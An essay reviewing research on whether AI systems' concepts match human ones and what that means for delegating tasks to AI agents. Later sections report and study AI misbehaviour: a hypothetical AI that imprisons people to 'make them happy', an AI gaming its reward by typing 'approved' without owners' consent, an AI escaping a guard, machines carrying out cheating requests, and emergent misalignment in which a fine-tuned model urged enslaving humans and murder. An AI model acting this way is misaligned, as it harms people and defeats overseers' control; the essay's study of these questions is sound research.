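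The researchers also checked whether the networks were unsure about the same questions as people, measuring people's doubt by how long they took to answer. This matters for delegation because an agent who is unsure when it should be will at least ask. On the coarse questions, the networks' uncertainty was almost unrelated to people's, with correlations between about 0 and 0.18. After training on human-like judgements, the correlations rose to about 0.5.

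### Do different networks arrive at the same concepts?

The platonic representation hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in *MAME*). It is closely related to natural abstraction. If it is right, networks come to resemble each other because they are all learning about the same world, and they might come to resemble us for the same reason.

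There was already some evidence for this in language models. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* found that the models it tested organized concepts similarly to WikiData, a large public database of facts about how things are related, though the similarity was only partial.

Two papers support a version of the claim. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or separate features by which a network tells images apart, in networks that differed in design, task and training data. The networks had some dimensions in common, and these were the ones that best matched activity in the human brain. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had language models infer concepts from context. Although the models had learned only by predicting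 text, their representations converged on a common structure that predicted people's judgements and resembled patterns of brain activity.

Object concepts in models that handle both images and text also resemble people's. According to Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency, *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du and colleagues, 2024) extracted 66 dimensions from models' answers and found that they correlated strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories of object. Models trained on both images and text made choices more consistent with people's than other models did.

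But the core that the networks share is small. Chen and Bonner could cut each network down to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions with little effect on how closely it resembled the brain. A network can therefore score well on similarity to the brain even though most of what it has learned contributes almost nothing to the score. Any alien concepts a network has would most likely be in that remainder.

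Muttenthaler and colleagues' results fit the hypothesis less well. Before retraining, networks trained for different purposes represented the same images quite differently, and their representations became similar only after the networks learned from human-like judgements. One network had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After retraining, it placed lizards with other animals.

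That could mean the network lacked anything like our concept of an animal, or that it had the necessary information and gave it too little weight. To help distinguish these possibilities, the researchers left each network unchanged and fitted a simple mathematical adjustment to its output. The adjustment could stretch, shrink or combine existing dimensions but couldn't add new ones. The table gives each network's agreement with people's choices on the standard set, where guessing would score 33% and the highest achievable score is about 67%.

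| Network and what it learned from | As first trained | After the adjustment | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, photographs with captions | 43.2% | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| DINOv2, photographs without labels | 51.2% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| ViT-L, photographs sorted into labelled categories | 34.8% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

For SigLIP and DINOv2, the adjustment accounted for nearly all of the gain in agreement with people. Those networks already had most of what they needed to agree with people but weighted it differently, so a fairly simple translation existed between their representations and ours. For ViT-L, the adjustment was not enough. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't cover these networks, but the results resemble the pattern they describe, in which some concepts have a translation in another mind and others may not.

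This also bears on the argument about brains and hardware. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave all their networks the same basic design because earlier work had found that design made no significant difference to how closely a network matched human similarity judgements, while training data and the purpose of training made a large difference. So, at least for vision networks, how much a system differs from us depends more on what it has learned than on what it is made of.

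None of this work tests natural abstraction in its strongest form. People took the photographs, usually of things that interested them, and wrote the captions and the text. Networks trained on this material could converge on human concepts even if other minds, learning about the same world through different senses, would not. A proper test would require systems that had learned about the world with as little human selection as possible.

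### Features that people can't name

A mismatch is most worrying when a system relies on a distinction that no person makes, since nobody would think to mention it in an instruction. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) suggests what such distinctions might look like. People labelled 1,059 dimensions taken from vision networks, using a grid of 64 images for each, and three AI models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, described the same grids. Many dimensions were easy to name, such as those whose grids showed cooked food, round objects or plants. But Gemini 3.6 Flash described one grid as an assortment of animals, foods, vehicles, people and landscapes with no unifying theme.

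A dimension like that might be noise, or it might be a distinction that the network uses and we have no word for. Looking at more pictures may not reveal which. The AI models' labels matched the majority human label for 52% of dimensions, and the researchers warn that such descriptions can't simply replace human judgement. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use one AI system to explain what is going on inside another. How serious it is depends again on the human baseline. A figure of 52% would be alarming if a single person matched the majority label 90% of the time, but much less so if a single person matched it 60% of the time.

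Networks also differ from people in how they process the fine detail of an image. *MAME* looked for metamers, which are images that differ physically but look the same to an observer. It found that people and ResNet50, a standard image classifier, agreed well on high-level features, such as those that distinguish one kind of object from another, but not on low-level features, such as fine texture. The difference will rarely matter to a principal who asks for a picture of a cat, but it might matter to an inspector who relies on a network to spot hairline cracks.

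The measurements don't settle how human-like a network is. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and researchers often report the layer that matches people best. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, networks of several designs matched people well overall, but the best layer varied widely. For some it was the last layer, and for networks trained on images with text it was in the middle. A good match in a middle layer doesn't guarantee that the network uses that representation to produce its answer.

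The stranger cases involve what language models infer from training. Liu and colleagues found that training models for empathy made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, which is hard to picture in a person. But the effect may have a human explanation, such as a habit of agreeing with whatever a distressed person believes. Until researchers know which features of a model produce this kind of generalization, the effect is only suggestive evidence of an alien concept.

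### One person against another, word by word

Most of these studies compare a model with an average of many people. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) also compared individuals in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, so their study is closer to this section's question. They used existing ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered matters such as how exciting "flower" is or how easily it brings an image to mind. Six measured how much people experience flowers through a particular sense, such as smell, and five measured how much they experience them by moving a particular part of the body, such as the torso.

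For each scale, the researchers correlated every person's ratings with every other person's, and the ratings from each run of a model with each person's. The table shows on how many scales they found no evidence that the model was further from a person than another person was.

| Model | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
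| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

These models date from around 2023, and GPT-4 already fell within the range of human disagreement on most scales. The gap was widest for movement, as one would expect of a system that has read about physical actions but never performed them. Models trained on images as well as text did better on the scales related to vision. These results partly recall the finding that people born blind learn a great deal about colour from language, but even GPT-4 had evidently not learned enough from language to fall within that range on most of the movement scales.

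Suppose each person's ratings combine a shared consensus with personal quirks, and the ratings of any two people correlate at 0.49. A model that reproduced the consensus exactly would correlate with each person at √0.49, or 0.7. A model that only tied with another person, at 0.49, would be about as far from the consensus as an ordinary person is. It would have quirks of its own, as a person does, but the problem is that every copy of the model would share them.

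### A crowd made from one model

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) uses small language models to simulate populations of people and tests whether the simulated people differ from each other as real people do. The tests use two tasks with existing human data.

In the first, people had picked the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", from 88 colour chips. Everyone answered twice. This separates two kinds of variation, since people may differ from each other because they have different associations or because each of them has no settled answer. If one person's two colours for a word are as far apart as two different people's, the population may all share one vague association. For each word, the measure of real diversity is

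|difference within a person − difference between people| / √2

If a person's two answers for "obligation" are 20 units apart on average and two people's answers are 45 units apart, the result is the difference, 25, divided by √2, or about 17.7. The human average over all the words was 15.8.

The second task used Marti and colleagues' questions about animals and politicians and the same way of sorting people into groups. Among people, the estimated chance that a word has more than one version in the population was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians.

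Murthy and colleagues simulated people in two ways. They either raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes its word choice more random, or began each request with a description of a person's race, gender, home town, age and occupation. For comparison, they also used unrelated passages and passages with the words scrambled.

None of the models reached human diversity on the colour task. Only a few did on the animals and politicians, and for most words the method estimated that the simulated population had a single concept. The models also did not reproduce people's greater disagreement about politicians than about animals. Describing a particular person increased diversity less than adding irrelevant or scrambled text, so the descriptions evidently did not capture what makes people's concepts differ.

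The researchers compared versions of the same model with and without further training on the preferences of people or another AI, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The further-trained versions generally showed less diversity on both tasks, although Google's Gemma models were an exception in some conditions. The researchers suggest that the ratings used in training may be too narrow. If raters reward the answer most of them like, training will push a model towards that answer, and less common versions of a concept will drop out.

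*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025), the researchers' summary of their own work, presents this loss of diversity as a possible downside of making models safer. The evidence comes from ten open models with about seven billion adjustable numbers each, which is small by current standards. Some produced so many unusable answers that the researchers excluded those models. The researchers don't know whether larger models behave the same way.

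If larger models tend to share their errors, this is an important difference between human and AI agents, even where the average distance between the agent's concepts and the principal's is the same. Suppose 100 aunts ask 100 nephews to clear their attics, and each nephew has an independent 9% chance of throwing out love letters. About nine aunts will lose their letters, and it is very unlikely that more than 20 will. Now suppose the aunts all use copies of one AI system, and there is a 9% chance that its concept of junk includes old envelopes. The expected number of aunts who lose their letters is still nine, but there is a 91% chance that none will and a 9% chance that all 100 will.

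Shared mistakes also make second opinions worth less. If three people each misjudge a case 20% of the time, independently, a majority of them will be wrong

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

of the time. Three copies that make the same mistakes will be wrong 20% of the time, however often they consult one another. Real people's mistakes aren't fully independent, since friends and colleagues pick up ideas from each other, and copies with different instructions won't always agree. But a principal who asks a second copy to check the first should expect much less from it than from a second person.

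One advantage of the AI system is that when one aunt discovers what happened to her letters, the developer can correct it for everyone, whereas the nephews would each have to learn separately. This helps the other 99 aunts if the first loss comes to light before the system clears their attics.

### Predicting what one person wants

A typical agent may be very different from a good agent for a particular person. The clearest case is when a patient is too ill to speak and someone else has to judge whether she would want a treatment. That could be a relative or, in principle, a language model trained on a lot of text about what patients want.

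Overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between an AI system and a patient's relatives to judge what the patient would want. In a hypothetical hospital, 70 of 100 patients would want a treatment and 30 would refuse it. A system that always gives the typical answer says yes for everyone and is right about 70 patients. Relatives who each misjudge their patient 30% of the time, whatever the patient wants, are also right about 70. But the relatives correctly report 21 of the 30 refusals, while the system reports none. The system is therefore better for patients with typical wishes and worse for those with unusual ones.

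A fair test would ask a person and a model the same questions about the same patients, and report results separately for patients whose wishes are unusual. It would also have to specify how much the model is told about each patient. Without any information about the patient, a model can't do better than giving the typical answer. A description of her age, occupation and home town might not help much, judging by how little difference such descriptions made to Murthy and colleagues' simulated people, but years of her letters might help a great deal.

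### Which reading do the measurements favour?

For current language models and everyday concepts, the measurements fit the first reading better than pessimists in 2024 might have expected. GPT-4 fell within the range of human disagreement on every general word scale, and it was closer to people with typical vision than colour-blind people were. But the first reading also requires AI systems to vary among themselves as people do and to misread requests about as often as people do. The small models in Murthy and colleagues' study didn't vary as people do, and similarity scores can't establish how often a system misreads requests.

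Overall, the evidence favours the second reading, that AI presents a larger version of a familiar problem. Where systems fall outside the human range, the reason is usually easy to understand. Models with no experience of movement differ from people most on words about movement, and a network that had learned about animals only from photographs grouped lizards with leaves. Most of the vision networks also came much closer to people when researchers trained them on more human judgements, as the second reading predicts. The nameless dimensions are the best evidence here for the third reading, that human misunderstanding is the wrong model, and nobody yet knows how the networks use them.

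These results may not carry over to systems that learn less from human text. Text isn't the only source of human-like concepts, since DINOv2 got most of the way to them from photographs without captions or labels. But what a network is trained to do also matters. ViT-L, which was trained to sort photographs into categories, had the best score of any network on the boundary questions, at 93.7%, and the worst on the coarse ones, at 35.5%. Its training required it to tell lizards from ferns, but not to learn that a lizard is more like a dog than like a fern. A system that learns mainly by trial and error could likewise be excellent at the distinctions its task rewards, but treat other distinctions, including ones its principal takes for granted, in almost any way.

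## Does the gap widen for concepts that depend on the mind that holds them?

A *reflective concept* is one whose boundary depends on the mind that holds it. "Easy to understand" is an example, since an accountant may find a tax form easy to understand while the same form baffles her brother. Most of the tests so far have used concepts like "lizard", which apply to the same things whoever is looking. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to differ from people most over reflective concepts. If he is right, good scores on photographs of animals are a poor guide to how a system will handle the words people care most about.

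### Yudkowsky's ordering

In his reply under johnswentworth's post, Yudkowsky roughly orders concepts and expects the least difference over those that only help to predict the natural world. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts distinctly about electrons inside an AI, since electrons behave the same way no matter who is predicting them.

He expects more difference over actions and *affordances*, the things an object allows someone to do. A staircase is climbable for an adult but not for a robot on wheels, so "climbable" depends partly on the climber's body. The difference should be greatest where a concept mixes facts about the world with facts about how the system itself works.

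His example is "easy to understand". One simple way to write this concept down is to let T_s(x) be the effort it takes a mind *s* to understand something, *x*. Then *s* counts *x* as easy if

T_s(x) < k

where *k* is some threshold. The accountant and her brother use the same rule, but each puts their own effort into it. Yudkowsky thinks an AI may have nothing like effort to put in. It might instead sort problems by which of seven families of methods they yield to, or just by whether it can predict them at all. He allowed that "easy to understand" might be general enough to have a counterpart anyway. Current models that write out long reasoning before they answer do tend to write more for harder problems, which could be a crude version of effort.

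Suppose a woman asks such a system for an easy-to-understand letter about her pension. It could send her half a page of formulas or three pages with a worked example. If it judges the letter by how easily it can process the text itself, it may choose the formulas and count the job as well done.

She would notice that mistake at once. Yudkowsky is more worried about human values and *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to accept correction, including being switched off. He calls both heavily reflective. One reader explained that values might be reflective because much of what people want for its own sake concerns their own experience, such as being happy or out of pain, and because they also want some control over their own futures. A robot that wants only to minimize the amount of blue in the universe has a much less reflective goal, since the goal involves the robot only if the robot is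 blue.

This is milder than Yudkowsky's position in 2022, when he called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and thought that very little inside GPT-3 would translate into human thinking. Martin Randall, a reader of the 2024 exchange, suggested that a large disagreement in it might be between Yudkowsky's 2022 and 2024 views, but he wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had changed his mind. The earlier passage came from a self-described rant that Yudkowsky wasn't particularly happy with, and the later one came from a conversation, where people tend to be more modest.

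Language models that match people on colours and most word ratings are hard to reconcile with the 2022 passage. The 2024 ordering fits those results much better, because it predicts a good match on many of the things researchers have tested.

### Marriage, deafness and pain

Another reader asked for examples of concepts that are and aren't reflective in this sense. The reply listed "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Someone objected to the classification of "marriage". After a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce, a priest may say that a couple were never married while a neighbour says they were, so the boundary of the concept seems to depend on who is judging.

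But the priest could write down his rule, and an atheist could apply it. Disputes about marriage are therefore closer to the dispute about the cast-iron pan, and an explanation can settle what each side means. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for an appealing sofa, so a woman applying her sister's concept of "appealing" has to predict how her sister would react. Yudkowsky's worry is about concepts like "appealing", which depend on the reactions of the mind that holds them.

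If these concepts diverge as minds do, people with unusual bodies or brains should have unusual versions of them. Randall suggested that a deaf person will think about electrons as anyone else does, but will have concepts of actions and affordances that match a hearing person's less well. For example, a ringing telephone prompts a hearing person to answer it.

People born unable to feel pain are a harder test, because the concept "painful" depends on the mind that holds it about as much as any concept can. They learn the word from other people's winces and warnings. They can know that a hot pan is painful to touch, yet children with the condition often burn themselves without noticing. The concept helps them predict other people's behavior but doesn't protect them as it protects everyone else.

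The blind participants who knew the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't sort by colour showed the same split. They had learned from language what colour words mean to others, but they used that knowledge differently from sighted people.

We can't learn much from either group about a mind that is unusual throughout. Blindness changes what a person perceives more than how she thinks about herself. A woman who can't feel pain still knows fear, tiredness and disgust, so she has plenty of related experience to help her understand pain. An AI might have to learn all of these concepts from descriptions.

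### Representing a concept and using it as one's own

Several readers thought Yudkowsky had overemphasized reflective concepts. Lucius Bushnaq granted that human values depend on what goes on inside people, but pointed out that the same is true of anything people strongly influence. He expected a system that predicts such things efficiently to represent what people want fairly explicitly, because treating people as pursuing goals takes less computation than modeling them in full detail. He also expected, with less confidence, that it would represent what people would come to value after more reflection. He had found this kind of idea useful when watching a cousin grow up.

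Another reader objected that people often pursue things quite unlike the values they profess. Bushnaq replied that a good predictor would represent the professed values too, because people use those values to understand themselves, which affects what they do. He compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer.

Ebenezer Dukakis argued that he could learn to predict what an intelligent alien species valued and found easy to understand without any of the mental machinery he uses to reflect on himself. People usually understand others by imagining themselves in their place, but an AI wouldn't have to. In terms of the formula above, it could learn T for people as a fact about them, much as a vet learns what a dog can safely eat. It could then write a clear letter about a pension even if understanding the letter took it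 no effort.

The worry also has an awkward consequence for pessimists, which came up in the thread. An AI with no notion of "easy to understand" might be bad at persuading a guard to let it out, because its arguments could be too complicated for the guard to follow.

David Jilk was the reader who argued that a mind unable to grasp our concepts couldn't use our science either. In *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence* (2017), he had already argued that an AI able to sustain an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of self-improvement, must have a faculty for concepts and language that works much like ours. He added that such an AI would probably question its own values and purposes. That would require some reflective concepts, though not necessarily ours, and an AI that re-examines its values might drop the ones people had given it.

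Bushnaq and Dukakis show how an AI could represent a human reflective concept as a fact about people, but not that it would use the concept as its own, in the way that pain makes someone pull her hand back. Bushnaq said he saw little reason for an AI's representations of human values to be related to its own values in a way we would like. He thought they would be useful mainly to researchers, who might find a decent description of human values inside the system. Jilk's argument does concern use, since a system can't do physics from our textbooks without reasoning in our terms. But those terms are mostly words like "electron", for which Yudkowsky already expects a good match.

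A year and a half later, johnswentworth made much the same distinction. He thought "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for any system that predicts people, but he didn't expect an AI to use it internally as a person does. He wasn't very troubled by this, because the first jobs he would give a strong AI are in science and engineering.

He had also come to doubt that corrigibility is reflective. Yudkowsky identifies it by having an AI imagine that it is prone to errors and is building a second AI, and asking how it would want the second AI to behave when its builder makes a mistake. This method is very reflective, but a designer might be able to specify the behaviour itself, such as stopping when told to, without asking any mind to examine itself.

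For the pension letter, the system only needs to represent the woman's concept and act on it. An actor can play a murderer without wanting to kill, and a system could similarly write for human readers without sharing their concepts. The risk is greater when an instruction leaves open whose concept applies, or when the system has to judge for itself whether a plan is acceptable and has nobody to ask.

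The word ratings that Xu and colleagues used give mixed support to Yudkowsky's ordering. GPT-4 missed the human range on most of the movement scales, which fits his view of actions. But it fell within the range on all the general scales, including how exciting a word is, and "exciting" looks like a reflective concept. These ratings are about what people would say, however, so they test only whether the model represents a human reaction.

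### What models report about their own states

Researchers have started to test whether a system has concepts of its own states by changing those states and asking the system what it notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests on several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a control text, which left a pattern that stood for "all caps". They then told the model that someone might inject "thoughts" into it, and on some trials added the pattern to its activity. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time, before they had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

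A model can detect an injected concept without reporting it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied that a concept had been injected, although its intermediate layers carried clear signs of detection. These signs faded in the last layers. After the model was given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate at which it reported injected concepts rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

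Even with the document, the model had trouble telling which of nine concepts was involved. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the right one, up from 0.61 without the document. Perfect identification would take log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, if the nine were equally common.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the states that a model is able to put into words. At each layer, a language model's state is a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated how a small change to that list at layer ℓ would affect the last layer, then averaged the effect over a thousand prompts:

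J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the state at layer ℓ, and h_final is the state at the last layer, at the same or a later point in the text. Multiplying a state by J_ℓ and converting the result into word scores gives a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The averaging picks out what the model is generally disposed to say and discounts what it would say in one particular context.

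When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, this lens showed "soccer" just before the model named it. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model reported rugby. They also split the patterns for many concepts into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only about 6 or 7% of the variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

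The lens also picked up words for emotions and progress. While Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, "halfway" and "done" appeared. In safety tests, "panic" sometimes appeared when the model's answer showed no sign of it, and "damn" appeared when a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. Some reactions, such as empathy while reading a user's message, emerged only after the training that turns a model into an assistant, so at least some of a model's apparent reactions come from how its developers trained it.

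Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the corresponding patterns largely reversed the improvement, so the representation of honesty evidently helped guide the model's behaviour. The experiment doesn't establish how closely the model's concept of honesty matches a person's in unfamiliar cases.

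### Borrowed words

All of this evidence is in human words because the tests can't produce anything else. The basic lens can label a state only with a single item from the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. If a model did sort problems by seven families of methods, the lens would show the nearest human words or nothing recognizable. The word "panic" in the lens means the model is in a state that makes it more likely to produce that word. That state could be something like fear in the model, or it could be a representation of how a frightened character would react.

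The questions also supply human words. The prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that the researcher can inject "thoughts" into its "mind". Under the grading rules, a model fails the test if it replies that it has no thoughts or mental states and so can't detect any. That reply might be a mistake, or it might be the most accurate one available to a system whose states don't fit those words.

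A model can also report a state accurately but be wrong about where it came from. Gurnee and colleagues injected nothing into a model but made it begin its reply by claiming to have detected an injected thought. Its most likely next word was "elephant". The lens showed "elephant" in the model's state as it read the question, so the report matched a real state, but the claim that someone had injected it was false.

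Much of what guides a model also never enters the part of its processing that it can put into words. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage set in the past, it used the past tense correctly, but the word "past" didn't appear in the lens. The word appeared only when they asked when the events took place. Asking a model about its concepts may therefore bring up a human label that the model didn't use to do the task.

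Readers had argued about a similar problem in 2024. One thought the features researchers had extracted from Claude Sonnet and GPT-4 were recognizable enough to nearly settle the matter in favour of natural abstraction. The GPT-4 work's first author disagreed in a comment under johnswentworth's post, saying that most such features have no simple explanation that predicts when they will be active. His team's 16 million features also captured only enough of GPT-4 to perform as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

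"Difficult" would be a good test of whether a model has borrowed a human concept or has its own, because people and models find different things difficult. Most people would struggle to recite the capital of every country, which a language model does easily. For years, models had trouble counting the letters in a word, which a child can do. Researchers could check which tasks make "difficult" appear in the lens. If it appears for tasks that people find hard, even when the model does them easily, the model is representing a fact about people. If it appears instead for tasks the model is about to get wrong, the model has attached the human word to something about itself.

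The closest evidence is the exception in Wynn and colleagues' experiment, where human-like similarities didn't significantly help with new actions when the ratings were of difficulty. We would expect this from Yudkowsky's ordering, but also from the researchers' simpler explanation that people disagree too much about what is difficult.

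## Do AI agents fail in the ways that human agents do?

An AI system could understand exactly what a woman means when she asks for an easy-to-understand letter and still not try to write one. In the most serious failures on record, the agents seem to have understood what people wanted.

### Knowing a concept and aiming at it

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, imagines an AI trained to make people happy. During training it tells jokes, buys flowers and listens to people who need to talk. Once it is far more capable, it locks each person in a separate cell and pumps them full of opiates. It had been pursuing something that matched happiness in every training situation, but not in the extreme situations its new abilities made possible.

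In Soares's other example, the AI behaves just as kindly in training but never pursues any concept of happiness. Its kindness comes from other drives, such as desires for energy and memory, that happen to balance in a way that produces it. When the AI gains more power, the drives no longer balance this way, and it spends most of the universe's resources on things that have little to do with happiness.

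Soares thinks these failures need different remedies. The jailer's concept of happiness has to match ours even in extreme cases, while the AI with mixed drives first has to be made to pursue a single concept. He objects to calling either failure "misgeneralization", and compares the AI with mixed drives to our primate ancestors. Evolution favoured primates that left many descendants, but they weren't trying to maximize that number. The people who invented condoms weren't misapplying a concept of reproductive fitness, because that concept had never guided them.

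Soares accepts that any AI clever enough to imprison everyone would know that people don't call this happiness, and points out that GPT-4 could already explain why. But the concept an AI uses to explain a word may not be the one that guides its behaviour. Developers could reward an AI for making people happy, separately teach it what people mean by "happy", and end up with two concepts that differ in extreme cases. A commenter in the 2024 thread gave an everyday example. He knows his neighbour would be very happy to receive $10,000 from him, but the neighbour has no way of making him want to hand over the money.

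An explanation would have saved the pan, but it may do little for an agent that talks with one concept and acts on another.

### The AI that thinks in quantum fields

This could happen even in a system that answers every question correctly, such as Wentworth's imaginary AI, which models the whole world as quantum fields. If developers want it to make plans that a company's owners would accept, its goal still has to be some pattern in the fields.

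Nobody could write that goal by hand, because nobody could pick out the owners among the field values. The developers would have to reward the system whenever it produced a plan that the owners accepted, and hope that it learned to aim at their acceptance. Suppose that in all 10,000 training cases, one of the owners typed "approved" in a log whenever they were content with a plan. A system that aimed to make the owners content would receive the same rewards as one that aimed to get the word into the log. The difference hardly matters while an owner does the typing, but once the system runs the company alone, a system that aimed at the word could type it without the owners' approval.

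Wentworth suggested that even an exam might push a system in this direction. The system could do better by predicting which answer the marker will accept than by working out what the question means, and exam coaches give students similar advice. He was playing devil's advocate, though, and put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien concepts at perhaps 10 to 20%.

Ebenezer Dukakis replied that this was the ordinary problem of getting a system to generalize beyond its training data. Engineers already hold back some of their data, test the system on it and retrain if it does badly. He also expected a system trained on a lot of English to develop a solid translation between its own model of the world and English. Since training tends to favour simple solutions, he thought its concepts would probably lean towards those of an English speaker. If the translation failed on new cases,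 he expected the failures to be fairly obvious.

Another participant answered that the held-back data usually comes from the same source as the training data, so it contains the same accidental patterns. If the owners typed "approved" in every training case they were happy with, they will have typed it in the test cases too, and both systems will get perfect test scores.

I think Dukakis is right about the kind of problem this is. It doesn't require an alien mind, since the image classifier that mistook snow for a wolf had the same fault and would have passed any test in which all the wolves stood in snow. But the reply about test data is also right, and it applies even to systems with entirely human concepts, because a person can aim at the word in the log as easily as a machine can.

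Charlie Steiner, another commenter, doubted that a system has one correct goal to generalize to. A thermostat's goal could be described as keeping the room at 20 degrees or only keeping its sensor at 20 degrees, and nothing inside the thermostat determines which description is right. People are more complex, but their goals are ambiguous too. A man who wants to live a long time but drives every day may be underestimating the danger, or he may care more about other things. A reader objected that people, unlike thermostats, do have goals that some outcomes would satisfy and others would not. Otherwise there would be no difference between an AI that was aligned with someone and one that wasn't.

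### When machines obey too readily

Human and machine agents can also behave differently when the instruction is clear. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied people acting as principals, who could get an agent to cheat for them on tasks that rewarded cheating.

Principals instructed the machine in several ways, including training it on examples of what it should do and setting it a broad goal. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that people asked for more cheating under these two methods, whether they chose to delegate or had to. Both methods let them get a dishonest result without telling the machine what to do. A shopkeeper who would never tell her accountant to lie, for example, might be comfortable telling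 a program to make her tax bill as low as possible.

The owner of the pan lost out because "clean" was ambiguous, but the shopkeeper may benefit from an ambiguous instruction, since it lets her get a lie without asking for one. She would lose that benefit if the machine asked exactly what she meant, so some principals may prefer an agent that doesn't ask.

Köbis and colleagues also compared how human and machine agents responded to explicit requests. Principals didn't always ask machines for more cheating than they asked of people, but machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. A prohibition written for the particular task reduced this compliance but usually didn't stop it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, is more cautious, saying that machines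 are "often" more willing than humans to follow such instructions.

An agent that cheats on request is doing what its principal wants, so the two are not misaligned. The cheating harms somebody else, such as the tax office. A human agent who refuses to cheat is not complying, but the rest of us are better off.

Human staff sometimes refuse to help with wrongdoing, and their refusals protect people who rely on employers to behave well. Suppose a fraud needs the help of five clerks, and each has an even chance of refusing. All five will comply only about 3% of the time. If the employer replaces them with five programs that each comply 90% of the time, the fraud will go ahead about 59% of the time. These rates are invented, and the calculation treats each choice as independent, whereas five copies of one program would probably comply or refuse together more often. Someone who expected machines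 to behave like human staff would overlook the loss of this safeguard.

Developers can change how readily their models comply, so the size of the gap in 2025 may be a poor guide to its size in later models. Training a model to refuse is only a partial solution, because a model that refuses too much is of little use to honest principals.

### When one bad habit spreads

A model can also learn something much broader than its trainers taught it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained a language model on code with security flaws. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It argued that AI should enslave humans, gave users malicious advice and acted deceptively.

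Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) describes a user who said she had had enough of her husband and asked what to do. The model suggested having him killed. After further training, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned responses 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The effect also appeared in a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so it isn't specific to one developer's methods.

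Nothing like this seems to happen to people. A builder who learns to hide bad wiring may cheat in other parts of his job, but we don't expect him to start recommending murder. Someone using a human apprentice as a model for GPT-4o would probably have predicted worse code and perhaps some dishonesty about it.

The misbehaviour didn't spread when Betley and colleagues gave the insecure code an innocent purpose, such as teaching a class about security. The code had the same flaws, but the apparent reason for writing them had changed. This result looks more human, since we also judge people by their reasons. If a locksmith fits a bad lock to a customer's door without telling her, we wonder what else he would do, but we think no worse of him for showing a class how the same lock fails.

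### Assistants as characters, and as actors

On one account of language models, an assistant is a human-like character that the model has learned to portray. The model is first trained on the words of a vast number of people, real and fictional, and further training makes it write as one helpful sort of person. If it is then trained on examples that seem to come from a different sort of person, the whole character may change.

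Some invented numbers show how a few examples could have such a large effect. Suppose a reader is trying to work out whether an unseen programmer is helpful or malicious, using

P(malicious | code) ∝ P(code | malicious) × P(malicious)

She starts by assuming a 1% chance that the programmer is malicious. She thinks a malicious programmer would supply insecure code unasked half the time, and a helpful one only 1% of the time. After one such example, she puts the chance that he is malicious at 34%, and after two, at 96%. But if a teacher had asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer would supply it equally often, and her estimate would stay at 1%.

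The comparison explains why an innocent purpose might stop the misbehaviour from spreading, although training a neural network isn't the same as making this calculation. It also suggests that a reader guessing at a stranger's character is a better human model than the apprentice.

The account doesn't fit all the evidence. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. It would be odd for a villain to volunteer murder as marriage advice but refuse to help with a crime. Models trained to drop their refusals complied with harmful requests but didn't show the same broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that type of behaviour, which then appears in other tasks, but according to Nature Asia (2026), how it spreads between tasks remains unclear.

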